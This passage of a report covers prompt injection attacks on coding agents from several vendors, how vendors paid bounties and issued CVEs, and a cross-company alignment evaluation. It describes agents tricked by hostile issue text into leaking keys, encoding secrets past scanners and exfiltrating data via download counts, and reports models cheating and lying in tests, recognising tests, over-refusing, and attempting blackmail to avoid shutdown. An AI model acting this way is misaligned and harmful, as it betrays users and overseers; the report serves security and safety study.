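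The agents have to read text from strangers to do their jobs. They also held secret keys and could run commands on the same machine, so they lacked the separation that Microsoft later recommended as the Agents Rule of Two. Anthropic's tool copied pull request titles straight into the model's instructions and didn't limit which tools the model could use. A hostile title could make the model collect the project's keys and post them as a "security finding". Google's agent published its own key in a public comment after Guan added text made to look like a trusted part of the issue.

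GitHub had protected Copilot better. It removed keys from the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's changes for anything that looked like a key, and blocked most internet traffic. Guan got past all three protections. The agent could still find keys in neighbouring programs, encoding the keys hid them from the scanner, and the firewall had to let the agent send its work to GitHub. After GitHub had dealt with Guan's report, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, tested Claude Code and got past key scanning in a similar way.

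By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to a pull request from an outsider's copy of a project, so some projects were exposed only if they had changed this setting. The attack on Copilot required someone on the project to assign the issue to the agent, though that person couldn't see the hostile part. Guan gives no success rates. Guan calls this the first public demonstration of one prompt injection pattern across three major agents. The security firm Aikido describes the same pattern in projects using agents from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and calls its work "one of the first verified instances".

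### What the vendors paid and changed

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot agent |
| Severity | 9.4, critical | None given | None given |
| Payment | $100, November 2025 | $1,337 | $500, March 2026 |
| Change | Blocked one command, updated the documentation | Added warnings to the model's instructions | No specific fix recorded |
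| Reason given | Not designed to resist prompt injection | None given | Known limitation of the design |

Anthropic received the report in October 2025 through HackerOne, the platform Microsoft later used for its own report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. Guan confirmed that it could, and Anthropic raised the attack's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4.

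Anthropic's fix blocked a command that lists the programs running on a machine. Guan objects that other commands reveal the same secrets, and would prefer to limit the agent to a short list of permitted tools. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan didn't attempt a full bypass of the fix, so nobody has shown that it fails. But the objection became more plausible when Microsoft later reported that closing one route to the keys in a related Anthropic product had left another open.

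Google gave its agent new instructions but left its tools unchanged. The instructions make the model less likely to misuse those tools, but the fix depends entirely on the model following them.

GitHub at first closed the report, saying that the problem was a known issue and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with the part of Copilot's code that removes keys, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub then reopened the report and paid a bounty. It still called the exposure an "architectural limitation", but said it was looking for ways to restrict it and that the report had "sparked some great internal discussions".

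The payments don't follow the severity ratings. Anthropic paid RyotaK $4,800 for flaws in the main Claude Code action that it rated 7.8, but paid Guan $100 for one rated 9.4. Some of the gap is because RyotaK reported several flaws. RyotaK had also broken a permission check that Anthropic built to keep strangers out, whereas Anthropic had never meant the security review tool to withstand prompt injection. GitHub's change of mind fits this pattern, because it came after Guan showed that the attack defeated a protection. If the companies decide this way, researchers earn more for breaking a defence than for finding a missing one.

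### Why there was no advisory, and who needed one

The Next Web criticises the companies for keeping quiet and reports no explanation from them. It suggests that prompt injection is a grey area because the fault lies more in the model's behaviour than in the code, and the available fixes are partial.

This can't be the whole explanation. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* records that a prompt injection flaw in GitHub Copilot already had a number, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025. The Next Web itself mentions three CVEs for an Anthropic tool that connects agents to code repositories. It seems more likely that Anthropic and GitHub saw Guan's attack as a limit of the design, and a company has little reason to catalogue something it doesn't consider a flaw. But Anthropic also rated the problem as critical, and it is hard to see why users shouldn't hear about a critical problem, even if the vendor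 doesn't call it a flaw.

The silence matters most to projects that stay on an old version. Some projects run one exact version of an action so that a malicious update can't reach them, a precaution NVIDIA recommended for software libraries. RyotaK's work shows why it makes sense for actions too. Anthropic's own repository used the vulnerable workflow, and The Hacker News (2026) explains that an attacker could have inserted malicious code into the action and, through it, into the projects that use it.

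A project that takes this precaution also stops receiving fixes, so its maintainers need to be told when to move to a new version. Security staff learn this from advisories, and scanning programs detect outdated software by checking it against CVE records, but the flaw Guan found had neither an advisory nor a CVE record. Anthropic's new documentation could help people installing the tool for the first time, but few people reread the instructions for a tool that already works. The danger is probably smaller with Copilot, because GitHub supplies the software that its agent runs on.

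According to GMO Flatt Security, attackers were already exploiting variants of the misconfigurations in RyotaK's report before RyotaK published it. In this case, that weakens the argument companies sometimes make for a silent fix, which is that an announcement would alert attackers.

### Novee's attacks on the vendors' own projects

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security firm Novee, tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex on the vendors' own software projects. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes one such attack, in which a bot reads a pull request with a tidy bug report before any person does. The bot takes commands from the report, gets them approved and posts the results publicly. The maintainer finds the exchange the next morning.

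Meged used the default configurations, whereas RyotaK's and Microsoft's findings had applied most directly to projects that had turned off a protection. The vendors couldn't blame Meged's results on a customer's mistake, as Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

Novee disclosed the flaws in late July 2026, and Meged presented the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August. In all three products, one part of the software marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that label for a more dangerous purpose than the original check covered.

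Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's action, finding each new one after Anthropic had fixed the last. Claude Code ran 23 security checks on every command, but the checks treated one option of a Git command as harmless text, while Git treated it as the name of a program to run. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line. After that, Meged got secrets out through read commands that Claude Code approved automatically.

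The last flaw involved Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Claude Code could open any page there without asking for permission, including pages an attacker controlled. The site publishes download counts, so a hijacked agent could encode a secret in a pattern of downloads and the attacker could read it from the counts. Willison had listed a similar attack a year earlier, in which Claude Code's pre-approved network commands could leak data. Both times, Anthropic had approved something because it looked harmless and missed that it could be used to send data out.

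Anthropic handled the Hugging Face flaw much more openly than Guan's. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-54316, and the record at MITRE (2026), dated 23 June, lists every version from 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163 as affected. In the advisory, which GitLab reproduces, Anthropic thanks Novee, says that users with automatic updates already have the fix, and advises everyone else to update.

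The record was useful the same day, when the software company Red Hat opened a tracking entry, *CVE-2026-54316 claude-code* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* shows that one of its products, a set of tools for programmers, contained Claude Code 2.1.138, an affected version. Red Hat has deferred the fix, so the product remains exposed, but customers can find that out from the record. The security company Intruder lists severity scores of 6.0 under one version of CVSS and 9.1 under an older one, so a customer could reasonably treat the flaw as either medium or critical.

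The flaw in Google's Gemini CLI had the most severe rating. Google's advisory of 24 April, contained in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), lists a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. Gemini CLI removed secrets from the commands it started, but those commands could still read them from the program that had started them. Guan got past Copilot's filter the same way. Google changed how Gemini CLI decides which projects to trust when it runs unattended, even though this could break customers' existing setups.

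The CVE number came two months later. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the number to 24 June and describes how a crafted settings file could run commands before the agent's sandbox started. The number helped the warning spread, and ADGM, which runs an international financial centre in Abu Dhabi, cited the number in an alert telling organisations to treat the update as an emergency, although nobody had reported an attack.

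The Codex flaw involved AGENTS.md, the file NVIDIA had used in its demonstration. OpenAI's project ran Codex in two stages that shared a workspace. An attacker could get the first stage to write instructions into the file, and the second stage, which had more power, followed them. OpenAI's argument against NVIDIA's report didn't apply, because Meged's attacker only needed to write text in a GitHub issue. OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as untrusted input.

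Witts writes that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities, but Underhill (2026) warns in *Black Hat 2026* that other organisations with a two-stage workflow like OpenAI's may still be vulnerable. The warning is reasonable because OpenAI repaired its own project, which leaves customers to repair theirs.

### What had changed since April

Novee tested three vendors, and two of them published advisories and CVEs. None of the three vendors in Guan's case had done so by mid-April. Google published its advisory nine days after Guan's post, which is probably too soon for a company to change its policy in response, and no source connects the two.

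The kind of flaw may matter more than the date. Anthropic's advisory concerns a website that Claude Code approved too broadly, and the record for Gemini CLI concerns a settings file. Both are mistakes in ordinary code that were fixed in a specific version. In Guan's case, the vendors saw a model following instructions in text it was supposed to read. The distinction isn't sharp, because Anthropic could also have fixed this flaw in ordinary code by restricting which commands the tool could run.

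Events in September fit this explanation. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that Manifold Security found eight flaws in seven coding agents. A project's Git settings could name a command, and the agent would run it on the developer's machine without asking. OpenAI published three CVEs for the same problem in Codex and credited three unrelated research groups. This is a clear improvement, since OpenAI had sometimes closed earlier Codex reports without a fix, but the flaw doesn't involve prompt injection. In some agents, the command runs before the user types anything.

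Claude Code's history with this flaw shows another drawback of fixing flaws quietly. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped the program from running the risky Git command before the user agreed to trust a project. Manifold found the same behaviour in a version from June 2026. Anthropic fixed it again within a few versions, but a second route to the same flaw still worked when Manifold checked on 1 September. A public record of the first fix might not have prevented this, but it would have given outsiders something specific to check in each new version.

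Anthropic has also hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure and security community, according to SecurityWeek.

### What bounty programmes accept

A company's decisions on individual reports show what its programme covers in practice. Anthropic paid Guan and RyotaK but ruled Zenity's report ineligible. OpenAI changed its own project after Novee's report but had turned down other reports.

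The companies are more likely to act on a prompt injection when it ends in something an ordinary security team would recognise, such as a stolen key or a command running on the wrong machine. None of the paid reports was a jailbreak, in which users persuade a model to break its safety rules for their own purposes. A jailbreak doesn't necessarily expose anyone else's data, so it fits poorly into a programme designed for break-ins. Longpre and colleagues found that many people post jailbreaks on social media, and this poor fit may be one reason.

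Companies can also treat the same flaw very differently. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes reports that several coding agents could be tricked into running a malicious program planted by an attacker. By its account, GitHub paid a bounty and assigned a CVE but lowered the severity, OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable", and Google acknowledged the problem without giving a date for a fix. Amazon's cloud division promptly fixed its product and gave the flaw a severity score of 8.8.

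The payments didn't stop Guan from publishing or from quoting Anthropic's and GitHub's replies, so CISA's concern about bounties that require permanent silence didn't come true here. But Guan waited about five months after Anthropic's payment, and by then GitHub had also resolved its case. Publishing in November would have shown attackers a method that also worked on the other companies' agents.

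Competitors' employees also use these programmes. Microsoft employees used Anthropic's, and Brave employees used Opera's. The payments in these cases would hardly matter to a company of Microsoft's size. A rival mostly needs the programme to reach the right people.

### How bounties compare with rival audits

Guan and Meged each tested three companies' products and published all three results together. Microsoft demonstrated its attack only on Anthropic's product. A rival can report a real flaw fairly, as Microsoft did, but it has little reason to publish a comparison in which its own product also fails. Readers who want to know whether a problem affects the whole industry will usually learn more from researchers who don't compete with the vendors. These researchers also have interests. Novee gained publicity from a major conference, and a bounty hunter depends on the vendor's goodwill for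 payment.

Building their own agents doesn't seem to have given rivals a decisive advantage in skill. RyotaK, Guan, Meged and Microsoft all found ways to reach secrets that remained in a neighbouring program after the vendor had removed them from the obvious place. Three of them did so without a competing agent to learn from. Guan worked out Copilot's defences from the hard-to-read code that GitHub distributes. Rivals may have a larger advantage with products whose code stays on the vendor's servers, because knowing how such systems are usually built could make up for some of the missing access.

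Brave chose its own publication dates and told the vendors. A bounty hunter can do the same in principle, but may lose the payment if the programme's terms require the vendor's consent. The vendor also decides whether a report counts, and may underestimate it at first. Guan had to study GitHub's code to get a closed report reopened, and Anthropic reconsidered Tenable's report only after Tenable objected. Rival companies can get the same treatment, as Brave did from Opera.

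The reporters' bargaining power is harder to compare because the flaws differ. Anthropic took about six days to fix the flaw Microsoft reported, but it had taken four to fix the main flaw RyotaK reported. Novee, a far smaller company than Microsoft, got a CVE number and public thanks from Anthropic, while Microsoft mentions neither in its post. A rival has bargaining power mainly because it can reach a large audience and doesn't need the vendor's money. Microsoft could have used that power to ask for an advisory as well as a fix, but it doesn't say in its post whether it did.

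## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models by agreement

Brave, Microsoft and NVIDIA decided for themselves which rival products to test. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic instead ran safety tests on each other's models by agreement, and both published their findings on 27 August. They tested language models rather than finished agents such as Claude Code. They looked for bad tendencies, such as flattering users or helping them commit crimes, rather than security flaws that a patch could fix.

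### What the companies agreed

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both Claude models, as well as o3 and o4-mini, can reason, meaning they work through a problem in writing before they answer. The tests took place in June and July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. All these models are now old, so the results don't describe current ones.

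Each company ran its own in-house tests on the other's models through an API, which lets a tester send text and read the replies but not look inside the model. OpenAI (2025) reports that it ran all its tests of Claude over a public API. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore show how the models themselves tended to behave, though the finished products may have blocked some of the same requests.

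The two companies published their reports on the same day, and OpenAI recommended reading them together. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any right for the tested company to review the other's text before publication, as Mozilla later did with part of Brave's write-up. Publishing at the same time may have kept the exchange fair in another way, because each company knew the other was about to describe faults in its models.

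### The results in both directions

The table shows which models did better and worse on the main tests.

| Behaviour | Tester | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the developer's instructions before the user's | OpenAI | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, then o3 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 close behind | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
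| Avoiding false answers without web access | OpenAI | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which often declined to answer | o3, o4-mini |
| Staying honest under pressure | OpenAI | o3, Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 with reasoning on, o4-mini |
| Refusing to help with misuse | Anthropic | o3, Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini |
| Not flattering or humouring the user | Anthropic | o3 | Opus 4, GPT-4.1 |

### OpenAI's tests of Claude

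A developer who builds on a language model gives it a system prompt, standing instructions that should take priority over the user's requests. OpenAI put a password in the system prompt and sent messages designed to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. In one failure, Opus 4 identified the trick and wrote that it should reveal nothing, but quoted the password in its explanation.

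The hostile text in these tests came from the user, not from a web page, so a model could do well on them and still follow the instructions in the Reddit comment that Brave used to attack Comet.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for roughly 1,200 attempts per model. An automated grader scored o3 and o4-mini higher than Claude. OpenAI's staff then read many of the answers and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap, and OpenAI published that conclusion with the scores. In one example, a landlord wanted help disguising discrimination against families and disabled people. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader counted this as a failure because the model hadn't bluntly refused.

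In the checks, the Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted these better but had more trouble with encoded text.

In a gentler test, the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer. Far-fetched excuses, such as a "Tutor of the Month" prize, fooled none of the seven model configurations. The most effective message, a calm claim to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, fooled six of the seven. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on, so more reasoning didn't always help.

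OpenAI also asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models gave few false answers, but they declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of short factual questions about music and 33% of those about history. In a test about real people's lives, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also made more mistakes. On the short questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so Claude's caution doesn't show that it knew more.

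The final group of tests came closest to testing AI agents. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had built 13 simulated workplaces in which a model could gain by cheating. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and later found that using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each task 100 times per model and counted how often the model misbehaved or lied about it. Overall, it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Some models' reasoning included statements that the situation looked like a test, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

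### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied heavily on Claude for the testing. Agents based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of about 100 turns each on every model. Anthropic's staff also wrote fictional scenarios by hand. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, describes these methods and the main results.

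The models differed most clearly in how much they cooperated with misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help much more readily than o3 or the Claude models when simulated users asked about making drugs, developing bioweapons or planning terrorist attacks. They often did so after little more than a request. Opus 4 resisted better but sometimes helped too.

Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. All the models showed it to some degree. In the most worrying conversations, a simulated user described paranoid or delusional beliefs, and the model objected at first but later began to agree. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often.

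Every model tested would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down in scenarios that gave it a strong reason and an obvious opportunity. Even so, Anthropic wrote that it was "not acutely concerned" about large-scale sabotage or loss of control with any of them. It was more worried about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

The two sets of tests gave different impressions of which company's models refused too often. In Anthropic's tests, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% in extreme cases, while Sonnet 4 stayed below 1%. OpenAI had found Claude more likely to refuse, but it mostly counted cases in which Claude was uncertain of a fact, while Anthropic measured how often models refused requests they should have accepted.

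### How far the comparisons hold

OpenAI warned that its comparisons weren't exact, because it knew its own models better and had different access to them. Many of its tests also favoured Claude. For the tests that set users against the system prompt, human testers had found conversations that exposed weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. OpenAI had also designed almost all the simulated workplaces to catch its own smaller reasoning models. Claude may have had other weaknesses that these tests weren't designed to find.

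In the main comparison, OpenAI also tested its models without one of their usual protections, a developer message separate from the system prompt, because Claude doesn't have one. In the maths tutor test, adding the developer message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75.

Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that didn't follow OpenAI's advice for its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests required the tester to write the start of the model's reply, which outside users of OpenAI's API couldn't do. Claude also did much of the summarising and scoring, and might have judged other models differently from itself.

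Anthropic's most favorable result for OpenAI was that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. This is easier to believe because Anthropic's setup may have handicapped o3, and Anthropic had little commercial reason to praise it. The weakness of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is also credible, because the two companies found it with different tests.

The results for o4-mini are the best argument for outside testing. The model was among the most resistant in OpenAI's jailbreak test, but among the most likely to help with harmful requests in Anthropic's misuse tests. The tests measured different things, since jailbreaks disguise a request and many of Anthropic's simulated users made little effort to disguise theirs. Still, a company that relied only on the jailbreak test could have thought the model safer than it was.

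### Why nobody could check a fix

Brave could tell Perplexity how a Reddit comment had taken over Comet, and then try the same attack again. A finding that GPT-4.1 helps with misuse too readily is harder to act on, because there is no single attack to block or repeat. OpenAI and Anthropic could have agreed on an acceptable failure rate, a deadline for improvements and a date for repeating the tests, but their reports mention none of these.

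OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5 had improved on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse, and credited a new training method for part of the progress on misuse. Anthropic's results may have influenced GPT-5, but OpenAI didn't report a specific change it made because of them. GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests, and OpenAI described Anthropic's findings as broadly matching work it was already doing.

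Anthropic didn't name a change to Claude either, but it came slightly closer. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* quotes Anthropic as saying that OpenAI's findings had helped it understand its models' limitations, and that testing OpenAI's models "has helped us improve our own tools", which is a benefit of doing the testing rather than of being tested.

The exchange is hard to compare with the security reports by results alone, because outsiders can't trace any particular improvement to it. Microsoft's single report led to a new restriction in Claude Code within a week. The mutual tests covered far more behaviour and may have influenced how both companies train and test models.

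Because both companies had consented, they could run the tests with fewer safeguards in place, and neither had to worry that its rival would treat thousands of hostile messages as an attack. But they tested only each other's released models, and the company under test could refuse to take part again, whereas Brave didn't need Perplexity's agreement to test Comet a second time.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

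Before the reports came out, the two companies had a dispute over a different use of Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*, citing Wired, says that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API on 29 July 2025. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms forbid customers to use the service to "build a competing product", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

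OpenAI described its use of Claude as "industry standard" and said it respected the decision but found it disappointing. American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models at coding, writing and safety. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) adds that OpenAI defended the access as a way to improve safety as well as run benchmarks.

The two statements address slightly different activities, so both could be accurate. Anthropic complained about the use of its coding tools before a rival product's launch, while OpenAI defended comparing the models. The comparison could also help OpenAI develop its product, because a test that shows where Claude codes better than GPT-5 also shows what to improve before the launch. Without records of what OpenAI's staff did with the results, outsiders can't tell whether they broke the terms.

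Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Four weeks later, the two companies simultaneously published their findings from the joint exercise, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports. Still, Anthropic decided which of OpenAI's uses counted as safety work. A company that tests a rival's model through an API can lose access partway through, whereas Microsoft could keep studying the Claude Code action on its own computers.

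Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted more such tests despite the competition. In *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, he asks how the industry can set a standard for safety and collaboration while companies compete for talent, users and the best products.

### The second exchange that didn't happen

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a second exchange, and there is no public record of rival companies agreeing to test each other's finished agents. OpenAI and Anthropic did discuss another round of model tests in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported that September.

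The proposed agreement was more formal than anything the companies described in 2025. Lawyers for both sides discussed a legally binding deal covering a series of tests for vulnerabilities and other dangers, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of The Information's story. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

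Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests three possible explanations. Testing shows a competitor where a model is weak. It also gives the competitor the model's answers, which could help train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Finally, a competitor's written warning could become evidence in a lawsuit if the company ignores it. Elon Musk, who has proposed similar tests, said the liability for releasing a model after such a warning "would be enormous".

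The first two concerns seem weaker for this deal. It covered only models already on sale, which a competitor could study to some extent as a customer. The promise not to keep data could also have limited distillation, if it included the models' answers. Liability is harder to dismiss, but a company that refuses to sign a contract can still receive an uninvited written warning from a competitor, as Anthropic did from Microsoft. The proposed tests also excluded unreleased models, so they wouldn't have provided a warning before release.

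Competition law might be another obstacle when rivals cooperate. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit by four consumers who allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to slow down AI development. Testing a model for dangers differs from agreeing to delay it, and nothing connects the lawsuit to the abandoned deal. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that month that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption. 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, adds that Lehane compared such cooperation to the airline industry's.

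Those talks may lead to something more permanent than an exchange between two companies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies planned a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A shared body could agree on tests in advance, so each company would rely less on tests built around its own models. After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI said that more standardised testing software would make another round easier, and that government institutes and other independent evaluators could help with this.

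Researchers can also test models without a reciprocal deal. After the exchange, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later studied leading models acting as autonomous agents and described cases in which the models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, and none came from a competing AI company.

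## Whether AI flaws fit the CVE system

The CVE catalogue covers only security flaws, and many problems with AI are of other kinds. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, they found problems such as flattery and a willingness to help with crimes, which the catalogue would not be expected to list. Vendors have been less consistent about flaws in their agents. Some flaws in coding agents have CVE numbers, but those Guan published in April 2026 had none at the time. The catalogue's rules leave more room for AI flaws than some vendors' decisions suggest.

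### What counts as a vulnerability

The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect since 25 August 2026, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. In practice, this means an attacker can read or change something they shouldn't, or stop the product from working. The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters for agents because few vendors write down that a stranger's Reddit comment must not control a user's browser, though users assume it.

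The CVE rules mention AI only once, in a rule that forbids numbering authorities to decide a case solely on the type of technology involved. Notes from a 2024 workshop (CVE Program, 2024) summarise the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

Other rules deal with objections that vendors might raise about agents. A flaw can get a CVE number whether or not a fix exists. The record has to identify an affected product, but it can do so by date, so a service without public version numbers still qualifies. The record carries a specific tag if the flaw affects only services that run on the vendor's machines. An authority that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign the number.

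Vendors that want to refuse a CVE number can cite a rule that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique shouldn't count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A filter that scans web pages for hostile instructions is inherently imperfect, so a new wording that gets past it might not qualify for a number. Comet's original flaw looks more like a vulnerability, because Brave found that the browser didn't separate the page's text from the user's request at all.

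Insecure default settings should normally count as vulnerabilities, but a well-documented setting that the user chose to change should not. Anthropic could use that exception to argue against a CVE number for the flaw Microsoft found in Claude Code, which mostly affected projects that had turned off a protection. That argument is fairly weak because the projects' owners had no reason to expect that the Read tool could reach the key.

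### What a reporter can do if the vendor refuses

A vendor that is a numbering authority gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public, the vendor has 72 hours to do so. If it refuses, doesn't answer, or has a published policy of not assigning, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of authorities. The Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, have another authority assign the number within a further 72 hours. MITRE, one of the authorities of last resort, typically assigns numbers when the vendor has no numbering authority of its own or when someone has successfully disputed a decision.

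The procedure is slower for a flaw that is still secret. If the vendor says there is no vulnerability, the reporter has to open a dispute, and the rules set no 72-hour limit for disputes. This gives reporters an incentive to publish the flaw to get a quicker decision, even though the system depends on embargoes.

Some disputes are never resolved, and the record then carries a "disputed" tag and an explanation. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October, some participants suggested letting a group with several perspectives make final decisions. Others preferred to leave both sides' views in the record so readers could decide for themselves.

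NVIDIA could have asked a Root for a decision after OpenAI declined to change Codex, but NVIDIA might well have lost. The rules require a security impact, such as more access for the attacker, and OpenAI mainly argued that the attacker already had access.

The August revision also added a rule that an authority must offer a way to request a number without terms that restrict what is needed to assign it and publish the record. An authority that doesn't offer this loses its right to decide first. The rule should help researchers who can reach a vendor only through a bug bounty with a non-disclosure agreement, the arrangement CISA warned about.

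### Which AI companies assign numbers

Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA were numbering authorities for their own products well before they sold AI agents. OpenAI (2025) published its policy as an authority in November 2025. Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). Guan's report predates this, but Anthropic could already get numbers through GitHub. Among security organisations, HiddenLayer (2023), which sells protection for AI models, has been an authority since December 2023, and the Cloud Security Alliance can assign numbers for its own software tools, as TechInformed reports.

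OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with the model's behaviour, and refers people to separate channels for them. The company also says it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". A practical reason is that users can't install a fix on OpenAI's servers. But the policy seems to conflict with the rule against deciding whether to assign an ID by type of technology, which names cloud services as an example. Publishing the policy may also have weakened OpenAI's position, because it allows the Root to take up a public flaw without waiting for OpenAI to refuse. Callahan says Anthropic's scope covers services as well as software.

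The CVE Program's new *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other vendors' products, for an initial six months. They can't do this if the vendor is itself an authority, so OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't number flaws in each other's agents, Codex and Claude Code. If the vendor isn't an authority, the AI company must offer it a choice of authorities and can assign the number itself after 72 hours.

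A much larger competitor could therefore write the public record of a flaw in a small company's agent. To limit abuse, the trial requires that a person validate each finding, that the evidence be reproducible, and that the vendor hear about the flaw before the public does. The small company could also become an authority itself, which would give it the first decision on flaws in its own agents.

### Claude Code's trust question

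Three flaws that the security company Check Point reported in Claude Code show how well the CVE system can work. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) traces all three to settings files that come with a software project. Developers who download a project also get its settings, which they rarely check as carefully as its code.

When a user opened a new project, Claude Code displayed a prompt to confirm that they trusted it. The wording suggested that nothing would run without further confirmation, but once the user accepted, Claude Code ran any startup commands the project defined. Anthropic fixed this by making the prompt clearer.

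The flaw behind CVE-2025-59536 let a project's settings approve its own MCP tools in advance, so Claude Code started them immediately, without the user's agreement. In Check Point's demonstration, a calculator opened on top of the trust question before anyone could have read it. The flaw behind CVE-2026-21852 let a project send Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server. Claude Code began sending requests before the user had answered the trust question, and every request contained the user's API key. In some cases, a thief could use the key to access files belonging to the user's whole team.

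| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands at startup | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Advisory, 29 August 2025 |
| Tools approved in advance | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | CVE-2025-59536, 3 October 2025 |
| API key sent to an attacker | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | CVE-2026-21852, 21 January 2026 |

Both flaws with CVE numbers are ordinary software bugs. They don't depend on a language model's choices, so they happen every time, and Anthropic could fix them by making the program wait for the user's answer. Check Point published its full account on 25 February 2026, five weeks after the last CVE record appeared, so users had a warning and a fix before the details came out.

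### Prompt injections with CVE numbers

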